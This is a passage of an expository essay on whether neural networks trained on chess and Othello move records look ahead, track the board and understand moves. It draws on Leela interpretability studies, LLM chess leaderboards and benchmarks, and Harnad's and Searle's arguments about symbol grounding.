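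But averaging can't be the whole explanation. After about 15 moves, nearly every game reaches a position that no player in the data has faced, so there are no moves to average. The model has to generalize from positions that are similar in the ways that matter, and it has to work out those similarities from a list of moves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their theory and real games. They also say their results are evidence of error removal, not of new abstract reasoning.

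### Future moves inside Leela's network

The best evidence that a chess network can look ahead comes from Leela. Jenner and colleagues switched off its search and studied only the network that suggests moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network receives the current board and processes each of the 64 squares as a separate token, so researchers can examine what it computes on a particular square.

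They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed all those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple patterns might be enough for them. They also removed those that Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 puzzles remained. To find out which squares influence Leela's choice, they did the following:

1. They altered one detail of the position, such as where a piece stood. They looked for changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's.
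2. They ran Leela on both the original position and the altered one.
3. They copied the activations for a single square in a single layer from the second run into the first, and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell.

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, h4 should matter if Leela uses the fact that the rook will land there. Across all the puzzles, replacing the activations on the destination of the third move (counting both players' moves) had a large effect in the middle layers. At its strongest, this effect would cut a 50 percent probability for the correct first move to 13 percent. Only the altered square and the destination of the first move had comparable effects. The most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle would, on average, have cut the probability only to about 37 percent.

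The researchers then found that one part of the attention mechanism in a late layer often carries the information from the destination of the third move to that of the first, in effect from h4 to g6. Setting that connection to zero cut the odds of the correct move by more than three quarters in over 10 percent of the puzzles. Other parts of the mechanism follow the movement of particular pieces, such as rooks or knights. When the researchers stopped these from carrying information away from the square where the piece would land on the third move, the odds fell by at least as much in 60 percent of the longer puzzles. Leela's first move therefore seems to depend on what the piece could do after it reached that square.

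Finally, they trained a probe to find the destination of the third move from activations on the destination of the first move. The probe was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues note that they can't describe the procedure Leela follows, and that they tested only whether it uses information from one line of play, not whether it compares several. They also chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the other puzzles.

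*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer lines. Probes could still find the destination of the seventh move more often than chance, though their accuracy was low. Cruz also studied 609 positions with two roughly equal lines. Disturbing the activations on the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line. This is some evidence that the network compares alternatives, although a search program would examine far more than two lines.

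In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the activations of a newer Leela network into simpler features and identified which ones influenced its top two moves. The two moves shared only about 7 percent of their most influential features. Leela seems to evaluate candidate moves in parallel, whereas a person usually considers them one after another.

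Cruz says he can't tell whether Leela is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. Leela might have learned that a rook able to reach an open line beside a trapped king is a sign of mate, and might connect h4 with g6 without ever computing the position after the pawn captures. Even then, information about a later move would affect the present one, which fits the usual definition of look-ahead in this debate but doesn't show that Leela plays through the moves in order.

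### Finding the right move and playing another

A network that looks ahead doesn't always play the move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied Leela's output step to the activations of earlier layers to see which move the network would have played had it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer favored the winning move but the last layer switched to another. Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice at some point, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. About half of the puzzles that ended in checkmate needed only two moves by the winning side.

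Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead seems to have worked, but the later layers increasingly favored safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. Leela's training targets can't have favored the safe moves, because the search that produces those targets gave the winning move an average of 93 percent of the weight when the researchers ran it on these positions.

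As with Karvonen's network after random openings, an ability is present despite the poor performance. We therefore can't tell from evidence of look-ahead inside a network how often look-ahead decides the move. We also can't infer much about ordinary play from puzzles. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further on puzzles alone, it became much better at solving them but lost about 260 rating points in games.

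### What carries over to models of move records

Look-ahead is harder to learn for Karvonen's networks and Othello-GPT than for Leela. Leela receives the board as input, while they receive a record of moves and have to work out the board first. In Othello-GPT this takes about half of the layers, which leaves fewer for anything else.

Training on game records also rewards look-ahead less than Leela's training does. Leela learns to match the results of a search, so a network that can anticipate those results will have a lower loss. A model of human games benefits from looking ahead only where that helps it predict what people played. A model of random games doesn't benefit at all, because the moves don't depend on their consequences. We therefore shouldn't expect the version of Othello-GPT trained on random synthetic games to look ahead, or count it as a failure if it doesn't.

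Nobody seems to have run Jenner and colleagues' tests on a model trained only on move records. Researchers would need to adapt the method, because such a model doesn't have a separate set of activations for each square. They could still train a probe to read the move that the same player will make after the current one, but a successful probe wouldn't show that the model uses this information to choose the current move. The model might store it at move 20 only because it will help predict move 22, which is called pre-caching. Researchers would also have to show that changing the information alters the model's prediction for move 20.

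Litman's study of Maia-3 comes closest, since that network learned only from human games, though it sees the board. Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as an input, so Litman could have the same network imitate players rated from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, later layers had more influence on its predictions. The same shift occurred for obvious blunders, and it was no larger for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one, so it doesn't show that the network calculates further when it imitates stronger players.

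There is evidence from ordinary text that a model can plan while producing one token at a time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study finding that the chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares a rhyme before it writes the line leading up to it. This refutes the general claim that a next-token predictor can't look beyond the next token, but it doesn't show that a small chess network does so. Researchers can also train a model directly to look ahead. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess model that predicts a series of future moves along with the current one. The further ahead it predicts, the less often its moves are legal or the best available.

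### Predicting a player and choosing a move

Suppose an inexperienced player overlooks a bishop guarding a pawn and is about to take the pawn with the queen. A good model of such players should predict the capture. The player makes the move because the pawn looks free. If the model has a reason for its prediction, it is that people at this level often miss bishops, which is not a reason to play the move.

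A chess teacher could make the same prediction, and might need to understand the position better than the pupil to do so. So a model that reproduces mistakes may still understand them. Karvonen's network estimates the players' skill, and it plays better when researchers raise this estimate. However, a model could also predict the capture just because weak players often take pawns, without representing the danger to the queen. The n-gram models in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* use at most four tokens of history and can suggest illegal moves. When one of them correctly predicts a recapture, it does so without representing the fact that the move wins back a piece.

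A model trained only to predict moves can also be used to play. Someone could set Maia-3 to imitate players rated 2500 and always play its top prediction, and it would play decent chess with no change to the network's parameters. Some people would say that choosing a move for a reason requires a goal, such as winning. Training on move records alone doesn't give a model that goal. In this example, the goal would belong to the person who set the model up and to the players whose games it learned from.

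A less demanding requirement is that the model's choice should depend on the facts that make the move good. Suppose White can move a rook to e8, which is checkmate because Black's king on g8 is stuck behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. If the h-pawn stood on h6 instead, the king could escape to h7 and the rook move would only be a check. After this change, a model that plays the rook move because it is mate should usually become much less likely to play it, while a model that has merely learned that people like giving check should not.

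Lin and colleagues did a similar experiment on Leela with a position in which White's queen can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. The move works partly because Black's rook doesn't guard that square. When the researchers changed Leela's activations to indicate that the rook did guard it, the probability of the queen move fell from 28.8 to 9.3 percent. The probability therefore depended on one of the facts that made the move good. But 28.8 percent is low for an immediate win, and Leela gave a different move the highest probability. Removing a White pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate raised the probability of the queen move to 91.7 percent.

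By this standard, Leela chooses some moves partly for good reasons. Karvonen's interventions show that his network's predictions depend on facts that make moves legal, such as whether a pawn blocks a queen's path. To test whether they also depend on facts that make moves good, someone would have to edit the network's internal board so that a winning move stayed legal but no longer won, then check whether the network still predicted it.

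## What does the play of general-purpose language models show?

Karvonen's chess networks and Othello-GPT learned only from games. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 and Claude learned mainly from ordinary text, with some chess mixed in, and were then trained further as chatbots. Their games get far more public attention but are harder to interpret, because a chatbot that makes an illegal move may have lost track of the position or may only have trouble with the way the prompt presents the game.

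### Playing from a bare game record

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. People soon noticed that it could play chess. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave it the beginning of a game record, with a header that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, rated 2900 and 2800, followed by the moves so far. The model moved by continuing the record. It made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand, and it beat Carlini, a casual player. GPT-4, a more capable chatbot, couldn't finish a game against him without a few illegal moves.

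The model continued game records, which is not quite the same as trying to win. After 1.e4 e5 2.Ke2, a pointless king move, Black does best to bring out the pieces as usual. The model answered 2...Ke7, which is just as bad. White's second move is a well-known joke, and Carlini guesses that people who face it often respond with the same joke.

Carlini also tested the model on Lichess puzzles. The puzzles show a position without the moves that led to it, so he traced several thousand of them back to the original games and gave the model those moves. The model had to find every move of the solution. It solved one puzzle rated 2600 but failed some trivial ones, including one where it only had to push a pawn.

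He then used a program that constructs a different legal game leading to the same position. These games make little sense. In one, a player loses the queen to a pawn while promoting another pawn to a knight, then gives the knight away. With such histories, the model did only half as well on the puzzles. Carlini suggests that the model may have treated the strange moves as a sign of weak players and predicted more weak moves, or that the strange moves may have disrupted its internal board. Karvonen found evidence for the first explanation in his own network by editing its activations. OpenAI has not released the parameters of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so outsiders can't do the same with it.

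Part of the surprise in 2023 was that a model of English had apparently learned chess incidentally. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, quotes a later disclosure by OpenAI that GPT-4's training data included chess games written as lists of moves, limited to games between players rated 1800 or higher. GPT-4 therefore didn't have to learn chess from books and forum posts, but its illegal moves are more puzzling given how many good games it was trained on. The disclosure doesn't cover gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, though similar data would explain that model's strength.

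### What a better prompt can recover

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight found that most language models were terrible at chess and that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the exception. As Willison reports, Dynomight then got GPT-4o, a chatbot, to play almost as well by changing the prompt. Two changes helped most:

- The prompt included three examples of a game record with a legal move as the answer.
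- The model had to repeat the whole list of moves before adding its own.

Three examples are too few to teach chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the ability. Repeating the moves may help because it turns the reply into a game record, the form in which chess is likely to have appeared in the model's training data. Firestone, Millière and Rathkopf ask for this kind of evidence before anyone attributes a failure to a hidden obstacle. *Rauno's Shortform*, a forum thread, reports a similar suggestion that chat training leaves the ability in place and a little further training can make it usable again.

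The ability that the better prompt recovers is still rather narrow. Someone who understands a chess position can usually cope with a different diagram or an odd history. Carlini's results show that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did badly with odd histories even in the prompt format that worked best for it. A post on Lichess discusses a study in which ChatGPT's evaluations of positions changed a great deal when the board was rotated by 90 degrees. Rotating a position changes nothing that matters if it has no pawns and neither side can castle, because the other pieces move the same way in every direction. A model that evaluated such a position from what the pieces can do should evaluate it nearly the same way after the rotation.

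The prompt effects show that failing with one prompt doesn't mean a chatbot can't play. But the competence they reveal is in continuing sensible game records, and it doesn't automatically extend to the same position presented in another form.

### Current ratings

The leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* covers most of the newest models. Each model receives a text description of the position, a drawing of the board made of characters, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning, if any. After an illegal move it gets one retry, and a second illegal move loses the game. Its opponents are other language models and chess programs, some of which have known Lichess ratings that fix the scale. These are some of the results from mid-November 2026:

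| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium reasoning) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| Maia-1100 | 1628 | fixed | 537 | 100% |
| Random legal moves | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | 100% |
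| GPT-5.5 (high) | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 | 97.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has no entry. The nine highest-rated entries for language models are all versions of Gemini, though several of the ratings rest on so few games that their order could change. Gemini also led an earlier ranking on Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind helped to set up. Game Arena ranks models by having them all play each other, with over a hundred matches per pair according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), written by a Google DeepMind product manager, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings there in February 2026.

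A language model's chess strength doesn't closely follow its general ability. Three years after its release, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the top-rated model that doesn't write out its reasoning first, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, plays about as well as a program that picks moves at random.

Even strong models break the rules. Claude Fable 5.2's moves are legal 98.2 percent of the time, so if its errors are independent, it would attempt at least one illegal move in about half of the games in which it plays 40 moves. Karvonen's larger network broke the rules less often, though it is a tiny fraction of the size and had only the record of moves, while Claude Fable 5.2 receives the board in two forms. A general model's knowledge of the rules is evidently less reliable than what a small network can learn from enough games.

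### Three ratings for one model

Two other benchmarks set up their games differently. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) lets the model retrieve the board and a list of legal moves but never gives it the earlier moves. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives it the position and the last ten moves, and in some games also a list of legal moves. All three benchmarks tested o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

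| Benchmark | When invalid moves lose the game | Opponents | Rating of o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues | After three invalid replies in a row | A random player, then the engine Dragon | 758 (low reasoning) |
| Liu, He and colleagues | After five failed retries | Other models, Maia-1100 and a random player | 1948 |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | At the second illegal move | Other models and rated programs | 1334 |

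Most of the difference comes from the rating scales. A player that picks legal moves at random has a rating of 1524 in ChessArena, where everyone starts at 1500, but the third benchmark sets such a player's rating at 400. The website of the first benchmark, *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, carries a warning not to compare ratings from different pools.

Kolasani and colleagues started with the random player because many models struggled even against it. They report results for 44 models, each of which played 30 games as Black. Models trained to reason in writing won 45.4 percent of their games on average, and the others won 0.7 percent. The others were rarely checkmated. They lost 72 percent of their games by giving invalid replies and drew most of the rest. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o drew 27 games, lost two and won one. It kept making legal moves until the game reached its length limit but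 rarely beat an opponent that wasn't trying to win.

This is very different from Dynomight's result with GPT-4o, though the two tests may have used different versions of the model. LLM Chess leaves out the move history, which GPT-4o seems to need to treat the game as a record to continue. The low score is a fair measure of how GPT-4o plays in that setting, but it is little evidence of how well it could play at its best. In an early account of the project, Saplin also wondered whether providing a list of legal moves turns the game into picking an item from a list.

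ChessArena's best-known finding is that no language model could beat Maia-1100, but it covers only 13 models, none of them newer than 2025. By November 2026, more than a dozen entries on the Lichess-based leaderboard had higher ratings than Maia-1100. Maia-1100 is itself a small network trained to predict human chess moves, so its success against much larger general models suggests that those models lacked training on chess, not that prediction can't produce decent play.

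### Knowing the rules and finding good moves

ChessArena also tested skills separately. One task was to name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, named the piece correctly every time, and 99.2 percent of the moves it listed were legal. But it solved only 8.4 percent of a set of Lichess puzzles, even when given a list of the legal moves. Maia-1100 solved 74.6 percent of the same puzzles, and o3 solved 55.6 percent. A model can therefore be accurate about the board and the rules but poor at working out the consequences of moves, so these abilities need separate tests.

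Memory is less likely to help in *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. Its positions come from computer-generated games that begin with six random moves by each side and continue with Stockfish playing at varying strengths. Each position has a single best move that isn't an obvious capture. When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, the best model found the right move in fewer than 40 percent of the 100 positions. Five human players each tried a sample of about 20 and scored between 40 and 75 percent. Newer models may have improved on this, since the ratings above rose a great deal during 2026.

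The most informative part of ChessArena for the question of move records is its blindfold mode. The model receives only the opponent's latest move at each turn, and the earlier moves stand in the conversation, so it has to work out the position for itself. Liu, He and colleagues compared this with showing the model a description of the current board. In this comparison they provided no list of legal moves:

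| Model | Trained to reason at length | Legal moves, board shown | Legal moves, record only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 64.5% | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Yes | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| o3 | Yes | 98.0% | 86.9% |

(Claude 3.7 Sonnet can also reason at length, but here it ran without doing so.)

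The reasoning models did much worse without the board, while the others did better, though sometimes only slightly. The researchers read the replies and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to rebuild the board in writing but struggled, especially in long games. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 mostly continued from the last move in the conversation, which the researchers describe as lazy and more like guessing.

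"Guessing" seems too dismissive a word. The test positions came an average of 47 turns into a conversation, and it's hard to see how a guess from the last move alone could be legal three times out of four. These models may keep some track of the board in their activations, as Othello-GPT does, without writing it down. That would fit the success of bare game records in 2023. However, the moves were often worse without the board. GPT-4.1 chose one of Stockfish's top three moves 29.3 percent of the time when it saw the board and 20.2 percent when it had only the record.

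### When the model writes out its analysis

Writing out an analysis changes what a language model can compute, because the model can use what it wrote earlier in later passes through its layers. It can write down the position after a move, consider the reply, and return to compare another move. Its fixed number of layers no longer limits how many steps it can follow. Such a model is also no longer purely a predictor of game records, because those records contain no such analysis and training with rewards has shaped what it writes.

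In early tests, the extra text was no help. Saplin found that models seemed to play even worse when the prompt told them to evaluate their options before moving. Models trained to reason are different. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, Gemini 3 Flash has a separate rating for each amount of reasoning:

| Reasoning setting | Rating | Games | Legal at first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 328 | 20 | 92.4% |
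| Low | 649 | 36 | 94.6% |
| Medium | 1866 | 27 | 97.9% |
| High | 1755 | 18 | 98.3% |

The difference of about 1,500 points between the minimal and medium settings is far too large to be chance. Since the model is the same, its play at the minimal setting badly understates what it can do with more time. However, GPT-5.5 went from 103 with no reasoning to 523 with a little, then gained nothing from more.

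The reasons a model writes for a move may not be the ones that determined it. Kelly says the thoughts of the Gemini models reveal strategic reasoning with familiar concepts such as king safety, but a model could write sensible remarks about king safety and choose its move on other grounds. People do this too when they explain a move they made by instinct.

On two of ChessArena's measures, letting GPT-4.1 write an analysis before it moved made almost no difference to the quality of its moves. Without a list of legal moves, it made legal moves 71.6 percent of the time when it could write an analysis first, and 74.0 percent in bullet mode, where it must answer with only a move. It chose one of Stockfish's top three moves 29.3 percent of the time when it could write an analysis and 28.7 percent in bullet mode. For Gemini 3 Flash, the writing clearly matters, but that doesn't show that each stated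 reason does. Researchers could test this much as they test an internal board, by changing one claim in the analysis, such as whether a bishop guards a pawn, and checking whether the model changes its move.

### Training by reward

Liu, He and colleagues also trained a model of their own, starting from Qwen3-8B, a small open model that was near the bottom of their ranking. They did it in three stages:

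1. They trained it on about 12,000 examples of text about chess, such as forum discussions.
2. They trained it on more than 21,000 analyses written by stronger models, keeping only those that ended in one of Stockfish's top three moves.
3. They let it analyze 56,000 positions and rewarded its answers.

The reward for an answer was

$$R = w_f r_f + w_l r_l + w_t r_t,$$

where each $r$ is 1 or 0, depending on whether the answer has the right format, the move is legal, and the move is among Stockfish's top three. The weights $w$ determine how much each part counts. Here are the results when the model had to find legal moves for itself:

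| Stage | Legal moves | Among Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| After chess text | 15.1% | 2.6% |
| After analyses | 66.3% | 13.3% |
| After reward | 87.6% | 20.2% |

Training the model on general text about chess helped very little. Most of the improvement in legal moves came from training it to imitate worked analyses, and training with reward then raised its rates of both legal moves and top-three moves. The final model chose one of the top three moves 20.2 percent of the time, which is not impressive, because picking at random from the legal moves would do so 14.8 percent of the time. When given a list of legal moves, the trained model reached 40.2 percent. Liu, He and colleagues take its dependence on the list as a sign that it may still rely on memorization.

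The reward does not depend on whether the analysis is correct. Two answers that end in the same good move get the same reward, even if one gives a sound reason and the other describes a bishop that isn't on the board. The second stage has the same weakness, because the researchers selected the analyses by their final moves. They acknowledge that some training examples may combine a good move with faulty reasoning. Reward can still favor sound analysis indirectly, since sound analysis should lead to good moves more often, but it doesn't guarantee that the text explains the move.

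### Queen, a language model attached to an engine

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Queen, a model meant to combine strong play with explanations in words. A group at Princeton University released it in October 2026. Queen joins two existing networks. A version of Leela's network with 240 million parameters processes the position, and SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters and little or no chess training, writes the text. New attention layers between them let SmolLM3 use Leela's activations as it writes.

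The researchers first trained only these connecting layers and some new tokens for squares and pieces. They used questions with answers that a program could check, such as which piece stands on a square or which captures are possible after a given series of moves. On new questions about legal moves, attacks and captures up to eight moves ahead, the model was right 96 percent of the time. They then showed it about 8,400 analyses by GPT-5.6 Sol and improved it over seven rounds, each of which worked roughly like this:

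1. The current model names three promising moves in a position. If all three are mistakes, Stockfish replaces the worst one.
2. The model explains the position after each move.
3. Another language model combines the three explanations into one for the original position.
4. The researchers discard the result if Stockfish finds that its main line is worse than the model's earlier one, and train the model on the rest.

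As in AlphaZero's training, the network learns to match the results of a search, but here the results are written explanations instead of sets of probabilities.

Each player played 32 games against eight engines of different strengths to measure its playing strength. Queen's rating came close to 2730, the median grandmaster's rating on Lichess. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports the Leela network's rating.

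| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | 2987 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Queen before the seven rounds | 1782 |
| Version with a written list of pieces instead of Leela | 514 |
| Version with Leela but without the training questions | 514 |

Rather than removing Leela from the finished Queen, the researchers trained a separate version that received a list such as "White King: e1" and tested it before any of the seven rounds. Its score of 514 should therefore be compared with 1782. Subtracting it from the finished Queen's 2697, as the headline in Novaknown could lead readers to do, would overstate Leela's contribution.

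The number 514 also has little meaning of its own. A rating $R$ predicts an average score against an opponent rated $R_o$ of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_o - R)/400}},$$

and no finite rating predicts a score of exactly zero. The version without Leela lost all 32 games, so its rating could be anything below a certain level. Another small model in the study also lost every game and also has a rating of 514, which is evidently the lowest value that the method gives.

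The last row of the table shows that attaching Leela didn't help the language model when it had no training in how to read Leela's activations. On 1,000 puzzles, this version avoided a mistake on the first move only 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 percent for the version without Leela and 73.9 percent for the version with both Leela and the training. A system has to learn to use a strong representation of the board before it can benefit from one.

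Queen's explanations are less reliable than its moves. Each explanation gives a move and predicts how play will continue. On ordinary positions from human games, Queen's first move avoided a mistake 97.1 percent of the time, but its whole predicted line was free of mistakes only 66.6 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the prose from 1 to 5. For correct use of chess concepts, it gave Queen 2.76 and its own explanations 3.61, though a model may be generous when grading its own work. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute Queen's low score to invented tactical themes that persist across rounds of training.

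Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether Queen copies Leela's choice and makes up an explanation afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen chose Leela's top move 46.2 percent of the time and a move outside Leela's top five 14.7 percent of the time. They conclude that Queen makes its own selection. The disagreement rules out exact copying, but an imperfect copy would also disagree most often where several moves are about equally good. The paper's sample explanation names the best move before giving reasons. Since the model writes from left to right, those reasons can't have produced the move unless the network had already computed them in its activations.

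## Can moves mean anything to a system that has never seen a board?

When Queen writes that a bishop guards a pawn, the reader knows what a bishop is, but the language model that produced the words has never seen one. Othello-GPT and Karvonen's networks have received only lists of moves. Stevan Harnad argues that symbols can't mean anything to a system that can connect them only to other symbols. His objection doesn't depend on how well the system plays or what researchers find in its activations.

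### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), strictly defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens, such as marks on paper, with explicit rules for combining them into strings. The rules are themselves strings of tokens, and they apply to the shapes of tokens, never to their meanings. The whole system must also be consistently interpretable as being about something. A thermostat doesn't qualify because, although it behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", it doesn't contain that rule in any form.

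Suppose someone wants to learn Chinese and has only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. They look up one string of characters and find another, look that up and find a third, and never reach anything they understand. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way, but they already knew a first language and the kinds of things people write about. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way, and that a system with nothing but symbols is in the same position. People can interpret its output, but the meaning then comes from them, as it does when they read a book.

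Harnad's solution is to ground symbols in the senses. To identify horses, a system has to find the features of its visual input that reliably distinguish them from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them. A causal chain then connects the name "horse" to horses, with no need for an interpreter. Once someone has learned "horse" and "stripes" this way, words alone can teach them that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and they could recognize the first zebra they saw. His test for meaning is therefore partly behavioral. The system must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He admits that passing wouldn't guarantee subjective meaning, but he thinks it is as close as we can get.

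In the paper, Harnad lists chess, logic and mathematics among the human skills that seem to work by manipulating symbols. He adds that people know from their own experience that their chess moves have meaning.

Harnad's *Language writ large* (2025), a dialogue with the chatbot GPT-4, applies the argument to language models. He holds that they don't understand what they write, but says nobody knows how they can do so much without understanding. He suggests that language itself may help, because at a very large scale the form of sentences partly mirrors what they are about. He rejects Alan Turing's original test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person in written conversation, in favor of one in which a robot also has to be indistinguishable in what it can do in the world. Even if a robot passed, he says, it would be hard to explain why understanding feels like something.

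Harnad's arguments are about words, so applying them to move records extends them. At first sight, a move predictor's tokens seem less connected to the world than a chatbot's. A chatbot's training text was written by people who had seen horses and described them in detail, while an Othello record is a list drawn from 60 tokens and describes nothing. A camera and a mechanical arm would give a chess program some of the sensory connection that Harnad asks for, but the program would still fall far short of his test, which covers everything a person can do.

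### The man in the chess room

Harnad's argument builds on one by the philosopher John Searle, who later gave a chess version of it in a 1999 piece for The New York Review of Books. Searle was discussing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov. He imagined a man who can't play chess locked in a room. The man receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a chessboard. He looks up in a book what to do and passes back more symbols. If the book is good enough, he wins games, and people outside conclude that he understands chess. Searle says that the man doesn't understand chess at all, and that running a chess program isn't enough for a computer to understand it either. The computer has no way to tell whether its symbols stand for chess positions, baseball plays or dance steps.

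Turing had already described much of this setup for a different purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he wrote in 1948 about a "paper machine" for chess, a program in ordinary English that a person could follow without knowing the game.

Searle thinks that neural networks make no difference, because a machine that manipulates symbols can carry out any computation that a network can. His argument would therefore apply to Othello-GPT too.

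The usual reply is that Searle looks for understanding in the wrong place. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (1999), whose book Searle was reviewing, answered that the man is only the central processor, and that understanding belongs to the whole pattern of the program and the notes the man makes while following it, just as a person can understand English although none of their neurons does. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, Moravec (1999) makes the same point about conversation and estimates that a person following the rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce each second of it. Searle answered Kurzweil that the man doesn't understand because he has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings, and that the whole computer has none either.

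The man in the chess room could find out much more than the man in Searle's original room, who answers questions in Chinese, though this exchange treats the two rooms alike. Unless the chess book is an impossibly large table of answers, it has to contain something equivalent to the rules of chess. A curious man could study it and notice that one kind of symbol always moves along what he might draw as diagonals. Eventually he could play legal chess without the book. To play on a wooden board, he would need someone to tell him which symbols go with which pieces and squares, but he would already know how the pieces move. In the Chinese room, he could study just as long and learn which characters tend to follow which without knowing that one of them means "dog".

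### How many readings does a record allow?

Searle also argued that symbols can be interpreted in an unlimited number of ways. In an article for *Scientific American*, he imagined the man in the Chinese room getting bored and deciding to read the Chinese symbols as chess moves.

In a draft reply, *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1989), the computer scientist John McCarthy argues that someone couldn't read a Chinese conversation as a stock-market prediction for long. If the character for "dog" stood for IBM, the reader might find meanings for the other characters that made sense of the first sentence. But the next time the character appeared, it would have to mean IBM again, and most of the characters around it would already have meanings too, so the reading would soon break down. Codebreakers rely on the same need for each symbol to keep its meaning. If a cipher replaces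 each letter of an English message with another letter, a message of more than about 20 letters usually has only one solution.

McCarthy's reply is a good answer to the claim that anything can stand for anything, but Othello shows its limits. Reflecting the board across the diagonal from A1 to H8 swaps C4 and D3, so the opening C4, C3, D3 becomes D3, C3, C4, which is also legal. The starting position has four such symmetries, counting the one that changes nothing, and every legal game remains legal under all of them. There are therefore at least four ways to match the tokens to squares, and no number of random games could show a network which one people had in mind.

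But the choice doesn't affect the game, because all four readings describe the same play on a board turned around or reflected. A network that recovers the structure misses only which corner people call A1 and which of the two edges that meet there has the letters.

### Is a bishop anything more than its role?

In *Semantic engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1981) gives a reason to think that games are a special case. He describes a formal system as a game in which players manipulate tokens by rules. Such a system is self-contained, so the weather makes no difference to it. The color and weight of the tokens don't matter either unless the rules mention them. A chess piece's type depends on what the rules allow it to do, so the pawns in an expensive set can be eight different figurines and still all be pawns.

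His best example is peg solitaire. Thirty-two pegs fill a cross-shaped board except for the hole in the middle. The player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole, removes the peg that was jumped over, and tries to finish with a single peg in the center. Haugeland then describes a game with two baskets and 33 dominoes, each marked with a letter and a number:

- At the start, D4 is in the "finish" basket and the rest are in the "start" basket. The aim is to reverse this.
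- A triad is three dominoes in sequence, such as D2, D3 and D4, or B4, C4 and D4.
- A move switches all three to the opposite baskets. It is legal if the middle domino and one of the others are in the start basket and the third is in the finish basket.

The two games are the same, though they look different. Each domino corresponds to a hole, and the start basket holds the dominoes whose holes are full. Switching D2, D3 and D4 is the same move as jumping the peg in D2 over the one in D3. If a network learned from lists of such moves, nobody could say whether it had learned about pegs or dominoes, and there would be no further fact about the game for it to learn.

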